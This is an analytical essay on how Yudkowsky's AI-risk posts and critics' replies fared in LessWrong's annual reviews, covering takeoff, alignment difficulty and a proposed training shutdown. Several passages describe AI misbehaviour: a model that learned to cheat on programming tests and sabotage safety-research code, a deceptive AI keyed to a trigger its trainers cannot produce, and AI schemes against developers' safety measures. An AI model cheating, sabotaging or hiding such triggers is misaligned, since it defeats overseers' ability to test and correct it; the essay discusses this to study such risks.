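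Yudkowsky's reply, in effect, is that evolution is the only known case of an outside selection process producing general intelligence, and that alignment broke down in that case. He tells readers to be suspicious of anyone who prefers other comparisons. The warning is fair, but one case can't show which of its features caused the result, and nobody was watching evolution for signs of trouble.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, posted *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) five days after LessWrong's staff appealed for reviews of posts such as Christiano's. She points out that people in a breeding programme might learn to game whatever measure the breeders used. She grants that developers can shape training in principle, but says they lack a theory of how to do it. Even a commenter who agreed with almost all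 of Christiano's list was unsure how the breeding experiment would turn out.

Language models now provide more direct evidence than either comparison. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code meant for AI safety research, though nobody had rewarded sabotage. This fits point 16 well. Yet the wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. They could influence what it learned from the same rewards, as Christiano would expect, but they had to find the problem first.

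### Would everything break at once?

Kosoy traces many of the 27 disagreements to the dispute over takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had debated in 2021. Christiano doesn't think AI crosses a special threshold when it becomes able to improve itself. He expects AI to join in AI research when it is no better at it than people are, and then to speed the work up gradually. He still expects weaker systems to transform the world first, through speed and low cost, and thinks they could help with safety in many smaller ways, so he rejects Yudkowsky's demand for a single pivotal act. A commenter doubted that such systems could make human alignment researchers obsolete while remaining worse than people in many respects. Christiano agreed that they probably couldn't, but maintained that they might still contribute a lot.

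Kosoy's answer uses a growth model that Christiano himself had favoured. Let x be the level of AI ability and k the strength with which ability feeds back into progress. Then

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1 / (k(T − t)).

Ability rises smoothly but becomes infinite at date T, and the time left when it has reached level x is 1/(kx). Kosoy proposes two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in mundane ways and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself, which starts out behind and then overtakes the first. Ability doesn't jump where the curves cross, but k does, and if k becomes ten times larger, the remaining time falls to a tenth. Christiano could therefore be right about smooth progress up to that point and people would still get very little warning. Kosoy nevertheless expects all this to happen later than either man does, because she thinks today's AI lacks several abilities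 that humans have.

Progress since 2022 has looked more like Christiano's account. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled that around 2018 they had found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything remotely comparable existed. They said they would have predicted badly if they had deferred to their understanding of MIRI's writing, although people now tell them that MIRI never meant this scenario as its actual forecast. Gradual progress so far counts against that scenario, but it doesn't test Kosoy's, in which progress is gradual at first.

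Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", which finished fourth, also challenges point 4. It argues that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. Yudkowsky's wording allows one exception, a worldwide halt, and he called for one in 2023.

### Evidence and judgement

Christiano finds many good considerations in "AGI Ruin", but his broadest complaint is that Yudkowsky is far more confident than his arguments justify. Most of the post, he says, either reasons from first principles or draws disputed conclusions from undisputed facts. Christiano argues that if twenty years of experience had trained Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict things better than people who lack them, and he offers to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky likes. Failing that, he wants Yudkowsky to write out the arguments, just as two mathematicians with opposite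 hunches about a theorem would settle the matter by the ordinary rules of proof, however good their past hunches had been.

Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky had struggled to explain himself in their debate, and Ngo thought that someone who understood these ideas well enough to be so confident would have found it easier. Ngo still valued the intuitions and wanted people who shared them to work them out in detail, for instance with toy models.

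Kosoy sympathises with this criticism, and adds that Yudkowsky's wrong prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson was "incredibly biased". But she thinks Christiano does not answer an important argument. If a rocket's designers have overlooked something, it is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to improve its fuel efficiency. When the target is narrow, ignorance lowers the chance of hitting it, so people should be very worried even without proof that any particular problem is fatal.

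The strength of this argument depends on how many approaches to alignment would work. Christiano thinks many could, and that a good part of humanity's chance of survival comes from the possibility that alignment is fairly easy. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of them would fail. Experiments can show whether a given method works on a given model, but neither man can measure what share of methods would work on a much stronger one, so both have to rely on judgement.

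Some researchers have since become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. The article itself is less optimistic. Good behaviour in present models is some evidence against Yudkowsky, but point 10 is about whether that behaviour lasts in systems that could overpower their makers, and tests on weaker models can't settle that.

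Kosoy had called Christiano's camp "Prosers", after his "prosaic" approach to alignment, which builds on existing methods, and Yudkowsky's camp "Poets", who want to solve problems on paper first. Yudkowsky objected that he doesn't think theory will work either, and that he wants humanity to stop and enhance its own intelligence before it tries again. When asked how enhanced people would solve the problem, he said that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". One reader found this coy, and the answer leaves his preferred plan without the detail he demands of other people's plans.

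Kosoy considered Christiano's list a reasonable starting point for understanding the two camps, though hard to follow in places because Christiano answers Yudkowsky's points without first restating them. Its usefulness as a starting point may be why it ranked so high. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), Mowshowitz had given readers some of the same help by reorganising Yudkowsky's points into a more orderly summary and marking where he agreed. Krakovna's post collected the views of researchers at DeepMind, and her self-review earned a $50 prize. Neither post offered a competing account of how things might go well.

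### "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky published the runner-up on 1 April 2022, two months before "AGI Ruin". The title was a joke, because MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but the pessimism was serious. He thought that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and suggested that people aim to fail with more dignity, which he defined by the log odds of survival:

log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives.

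On this scale, going from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one unit, as much as going from 50 to 67 per cent. The scale always rises with the probability, so it changes how an improvement feels but not which of two known probabilities is better. Somebody who wants to *win* may see no point in moving from 1 to 2 per cent, and may start to assume a convenient miracle because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky says that people who make several such assumptions are no longer planning for the real world, and won't be able to use a lucky surprise if one comes. He also warns against doing terrible things out of desperation.

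One much-discussed reply rejected the whole attitude, saying that its writer would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for survival, whatever the odds. Jeffrey Ladish made a calmer version of this objection in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but he found the slogan depressing and unlikely to help him do that. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the few draws that could still win.

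Other readers found the post a relief, or said it had persuaded them to work on alignment. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever helped. This seems right, since the dispute is about motivation and people differ in what motivates them. But his advice doesn't address how outsiders react. One commenter reported that his brother had decided not to worry about AGI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following.

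### Was it new, and did it have to be rude?

Yudkowsky says in "AGI Ruin" that nobody else had managed to write such a list, and that being able to write one unprompted is what makes somebody a real alignment researcher. Commenters on the post argued about this at length. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, complained that little in the list was new, and matched Yudkowsky's points with passages others had already published. One defender conceded that the list contained little unpublished material, but valued having it all in one short post. Another thought that some of the passages Hubinger cited made different points from Yudkowsky's.

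Yudkowsky invited Hubinger to name difficulties he had missed, and Hubinger gave five. One was that an AI can check some things more easily than its trainers can produce them. For example, a deceptive AI could wait to misbehave until it sees the factors of an enormous number. The trainers can't produce those factors, so their tests would never trigger the bad behaviour. Yudkowsky urged him to turn the five into a post and keep going, but thought his own points were more central.

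Hubinger won this exchange, at least on the claim that nobody else could write such a list. Christiano supported him by pointing to a report from his own Alignment Research Center, which describes at least ten difficulties of the same kind, about half of them absent from Yudkowsky's list. The voters evidently thought Yudkowsky's list was valuable, which it could be without being original.

The formal reviews of "AGI Ruin", one of them by Ben Pace, are short and admiring. One reviewer gives the post +9 for its "powerful set of arguments". Another recommends rereading it about every year and a half and says its last section, on the failings of the AI safety field, predicted trends that have continued, but regrets Yudkowsky's references to himself. A third stopped reading other people's opinions on alignment in order to form their own. None of the reviewers tests the argument, so voters who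 wanted to see it tested had to read Christiano and Kosoy.

The self-references were part of a larger argument about tone. One commenter praised Yudkowsky for building the field but said it was counterproductive to insult people who might help and demand that they admit he was smarter. Yudkowsky answered that he had spent years being politer, and people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He expected rudeness to fail too, but thought it more dignified to fail in a new way. One reader told him the post had already changed their life decisions. Another feared that most people, even those who thought they had a solution, would conclude they should keep quiet because they weren't Yudkowsky.

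## How have Yudkowsky's posts from 2023 onward fared?

Yudkowsky did not repeat his double win. The 2023 Review had 408 voters, and LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks 214 posts. Three of his posts made the top 60, and critics of his views took several other places:

| Place | Post | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" | Yudkowsky |
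| 15 | "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes: a Debate in One Act" | Zack Davis |
| 36 | "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" | Yudkowsky |
| 60 | "Comp Sci in 2027" | Yudkowsky |
| 63 | "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" | Matthew Barnett |
| 87 | "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" | Quintin Pope |
| 98 | "Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?" | 1a3orn |
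| 142 | "Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals" | Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky |

The winner was "AI Control", which is about getting useful work out of AI systems even if they are trying to undermine their developers' safety measures. Yudkowsky has little faith in that kind of plan, and one reviewer, John Wentworth, argued against it for reasons close to Yudkowsky's. Wentworth thinks scheming by the first very capable systems accounts for only a small part of the danger. He thinks the harder task is getting those systems to work out how to align far stronger successors, because people would struggle to check the answer.

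"Comp Sci in 2027" is a comic short story about a student who can't get an AI compiler to accept a program. One reviewer laughed several times on rereading it, and said that when alignment looked hopeless they consoled themselves that things could be worse, as in the story. The conversation with Alexander was a late addition to the MIRI conversations and continued their decline in the rankings.

### The call for a shutdown

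The sixth-placed post first appeared in *Time* magazine in March 2023. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, with no exception for armies or for governments themselves. They would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. The cap would come down as algorithms improve. By Epoch's figure, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so the cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually just to keep AI from becoming more capable.

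Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to keep developers from moving abroad. If a country outside it built a large cluster, he wanted the signatories to be willing to destroy the data centre in an airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for violence. He replied that he meant states using force predictably under a treaty, as they do under any other law, not attacks by individuals.

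The policy follows from "AGI Ruin", where he argued that only a worldwide halt would remove the time limit on alignment research. The case for risking nuclear war depends heavily on how sure one is of the rest of his argument. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas he expects an unaligned AGI to leave none, so he would accept a substantial risk of nuclear war to somewhat reduce the risk from AGI. Someone who thinks alignment will probably work would see much less benefit in that trade, and has to consider that threatening airstrikes might itself start a war.

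The post received only one review, compared with three for "GPTs are Predictors", so few people examined its plan during the Review. Its high rank doesn't necessarily mean that voters agreed with it. Voters didn't rank every demand of this kind highly, though; Tamsin Leake's "OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down" came 138th.

The main alternative at the time was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures fall behind the models' abilities. Evan Hubinger defended the idea in "RSPs are pauses done right", which came 158th. A reviewer found the post mostly reasonable in retrospect but thought voluntary promises were unlikely to make a company pause. The reviewer added that similar policies backed by international regulation might be roughly right. This is closer to the view of Yudkowsky, who never expected companies to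 restrain themselves, but it would still allow development that passes the required tests.

He and Nate Soares later made the proposal more specific in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas leading developers train on tens of thousands. The reviewer describes MIRI as increasingly isolated from the rest of the field. By November 2026, even Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, was asking for compulsory limits, though much weaker ones. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed that governments be able to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause.

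### Can predicting human text take more than human ability?

"GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" attacks a common reason for expecting language models to level off at about human ability, which is that they learn from text that humans wrote. Developers train a GPT model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its loss is

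−log₂ q bits,

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Yudkowsky asks whether a person doing this job for all the text on the internet would need to be only as clever as the cleverest author. He says no, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the line "7387, 83, 89", an author picks 83 and 89 and multiplies them. A predictor sees 7387 first and has to find the factors. Any computer can easily multiply primes of a hundred digits, but a predictor that can't factor the product must spread its probability over so many candidates that it loses more than 300 bits on the first prime. A predictor that can factor it loses about one bit, because it doesn't know which prime comes first.

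Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor numbers of that size. He uses the example to show that the author's ability doesn't limit what the training rewards. Ordinary text contains milder cases. For example, scientists write down an experiment's result after seeing it, but a model trained on their paper has to predict the result before it reaches the results section.

An imitator has an easier job because it only has to produce a believable line of the list, which it can do by choosing two primes and multiplying them, as the list's author did. Yudkowsky concludes that the task set for GPT models is different from being a human and harder, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

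The best objection came from Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, in the comments. Kulveit accepted that predicting internet text has no ceiling at human level but said the same is true of the brain's task. On one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and predicting the world perfectly would also take far more than human intelligence. People don't become superhuman by facing that task, because their brains and experience are limited. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that being an actual human isn't enough to do GPT's task.

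That defends the narrow claim but not everything he built on it. If both people and language models face tasks too hard for them, we can infer little from a task's difficulty about which methods a learner will find. A model can lower its loss a great deal by learning ordinary human reasoning, since human reasoning produced most of the text, and only a little by learning to factor large numbers. Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to the claim that training on human text cannot produce superhuman ability, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting minds will be alien.

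Readers gave this post 427 karma and the shutdown post 270, yet the shutdown post finished 30 places higher in the Review.

### Does it count that language models know what people value?

Matthew Barnett's post is about what MIRI used to say. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Its owner asks it to get his mother as far from a burning building as possible, as fast as possible, and it blows up the building and throws her body clear. Yudkowsky argued that human values contain too many conditions for anyone to write them all into the wish.

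Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 can recognise the explosion as a terrible outcome. It can tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and anyone can ask it. He thought this was close to a usable function that scores outcomes as people would, which MIRI had once considered very hard to get. He argued that MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more optimistic as a result. He did not say that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

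Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had always been talking about what an AI *wants*, and that getting human values into its predictions is necessary but far easier than getting them into its preferences. He compared treating the first as progress on the second to claiming that better ball bearings are progress towards a perpetual-motion machine. His colleague Rob Bensinger's post "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" supports him on the main point, since it was published in 2013, long before any language model could have prompted it.

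But this doesn't answer Barnett's narrower point. Someone who wants to give an AI good preferences needs a way to specify which outcomes are good, and in 2007 nobody had one that worked even on everyday cases. Having one now should make the whole task at least a little easier. So they disagree about how much of the difficulty lay in that part, and Yudkowsky's comparison is only an assertion that it was very little.

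There is another reason to doubt that GPT-4's judgement would be enough, and "When is Goodhart catastrophic?", which finished one place above Barnett's post, supplies the mathematics for it. Let V be the true value of an outcome and X an independent error in the judge's score, so that the score is

U = V + X.

A powerful optimiser looks for outcomes with extremely high U. If large errors are rare enough compared with large values, those outcomes will be very good. If X has the heavier tail, so extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, a very high U mostly indicates a very large error, and the chosen outcomes are on average no better than random ones. A judge can therefore be reliable on everyday questions but useless as a target for a superintelligence. Nobody knows which case describes a language model's judgement, and in practice the errors are very unlikely to be independent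 of the values.

Zack Davis turned the dispute into an imaginary debate, which finished 48 places above Barnett's post. The debate moves the argument from what a system knows to how it acts. Doomimir defends MIRI's position. Simplicia is more hopeful, because language models can describe what people want and also usually act on the sensible meaning of instructions given in ordinary words. Doomimir replies that a system can learn to behave this way without having the motives the behaviour suggests.

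Davis wrote in a self-review that he was proud of the post but equally disappointed that it had been necessary. He had bet that one person writing both sides could do better than the separate people then arguing them, and he thought Simplicia, the hopeful character, understood things that Barnett didn't. In a later self-review, he said he had started the series to explore his own doubts about the pessimistic case. He gave Simplicia a fool's name to show that he was trying out ideas and not staking his reputation on them.

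Posts by other critics did less well. Quintin Pope responded to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had predicted humanity's death. One of his many objections was that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, because it shaped the genes that build a brain, not the brain's contents. The writer 1a3orn revisited Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson and judged that Hanson's predictions had held up somewhat better.

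Pope returned to the subject in 2024 with Nora Belrose, attacking the argument that an AI will probably learn a wrong goal because so many wrong goals fit its training. They said that if this kind of counting were sound, neural networks could never generalise, because countless useless functions also fit any set of training examples. One reviewer disliked much of the post but grudgingly gave it +9 because they found that point so important. The reviewer later cut the vote to +1, citing Steven Byrnes.

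### The 2024 vote

According to LessWrong, 363 people voted in the 2024 Review, and 196 posts had at least one review and a positive vote total. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came first and had six posts in the top 50. At least two of Yudkowsky's posts received a review, but it is unclear where any of his posts finished.

"Universal Basic Income and Poverty" had 359 karma, the highest of the three most likely candidates. Yudkowsky asks why a hundredfold rise in productivity since the age of peasant farming has not ended poverty. His friends say it has, because poor people now own clothes and phones that a medieval merchant would have envied. He answers with an imaginary country where everyone has a huge flat and plenty of food but most people must work to buy oxygen. People who work 60 hours a week under abusive bosses to keep breathing are poor, he argues, whatever else they own. He suspects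 that some force he doesn't understand keeps recreating this kind of poverty and would defeat a basic income too.

A commenter replied that the condition has been easing. Average working time in the United States fell from about 2,000 hours a year in 1950 to about 1,760, and another reader added that the best-paid tenth of Americans now work longer weeks than the worst-paid tenth. These figures are some evidence against the theory that the gains keep vanishing, although averages can hide a desperate minority. The reviewer was more impressed by the disagreement among the critics, writing that many people found the answer to the puzzle obvious, "but they all think it's something different".

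The second post is a parable. Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, has the spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme tell doubters to ignore theory and look at the data: everyone who invested got back 144 per cent two years later. A Ponzi scheme pays early investors with later investors' money, so it also produces excellent data until it collapses. In Bayesian terms,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(payouts if honest) / P(payouts if fraud).

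Both probabilities are close to 1 in the early years, so the payouts barely change the odds. Yudkowsky has in mind people who expect powerful AI to be safe because present systems behave well. The parable fits them only if the pessimists' theory also predicted good behaviour at this stage. If that theory predicted early trouble, the lack of trouble should count against it.

Some readers thought the essay taught them more about whom to sneer at than about how to reason. Its reviewer gave it +4 and found it sad to have to go over the argument again. The reviewer thought the mistake had become less common since, perhaps partly because of the essay, but acknowledged that many people dislike Yudkowsky's style and suspect him of presenting a weak argument as his opponents' whole position.

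The same suspicion hangs over the third post. Some optimists say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works out the price. Earth, with radius r, blocks an area πr² of a sphere of radius d around the Sun, where d is the distance between them, so its share of the sunlight is

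πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

For Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, the same share would be $77.18, and he doesn't give that to strangers who ask. Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could support themselves through trade. Economists can show that a weaker party may gain from trading with one that is better at everything, but not that it will earn enough to live on. Horses did valuable work, but tractors still replaced them.

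Buck Shlegeris, who worked on "AI Control", complained that the title overstated the post's argument. The post deals with trade, while many people who expect humanity to survive think that an AI might spare it for other reasons. The arithmetic supports their view, because an AI could spare the sunlight even if human survival made up only one part in two billion of its concern. No review appears beside this post in the list of Yudkowsky's writings on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, so it may never have reached the final vote.

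Other people's posts about his ideas were also on the ballot. Rudolf Laine wrote about *planecrash*, the novel of some 1.8 million words that Yudkowsky announced in his 2022 ProjectLawful post. In a self-review, Laine called Yudkowsky this century's most important philosopher so far and the novel the most explicit statement of his philosophy. Carlsmith's essays are less friendly to Yudkowsky's ideas. One reviewer valued them for drawing attention to the argument that if extreme optimisation for anything but one's own exact values ruins the world, then other *people* with great power should be nearly as frightening as a misaligned AI. Another reviewer voted for the whole series and agreed with most of what it argued directly, but not with some of its "anti-Yudkowsky" messages.

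### Posts from 2025

It is unclear whether the 2025 Review had opened by 5 December 2026, or whether users have nominated anything by Yudkowsky. LessWrong's calendar shows that the previous three Reviews began between 1 and 5 December, so an opening by then would fit the pattern. The 2024 results came out on 7 February 2026, so a ranking of 2025 posts is unlikely before February 2027.

One post that will be old enough for review is "On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius". LessWrong (2025) lists it at 258 karma, with a reading time of 79 minutes. In it, two machines come across early humans and argue about whether creatures made of flesh could ever become dangerous.
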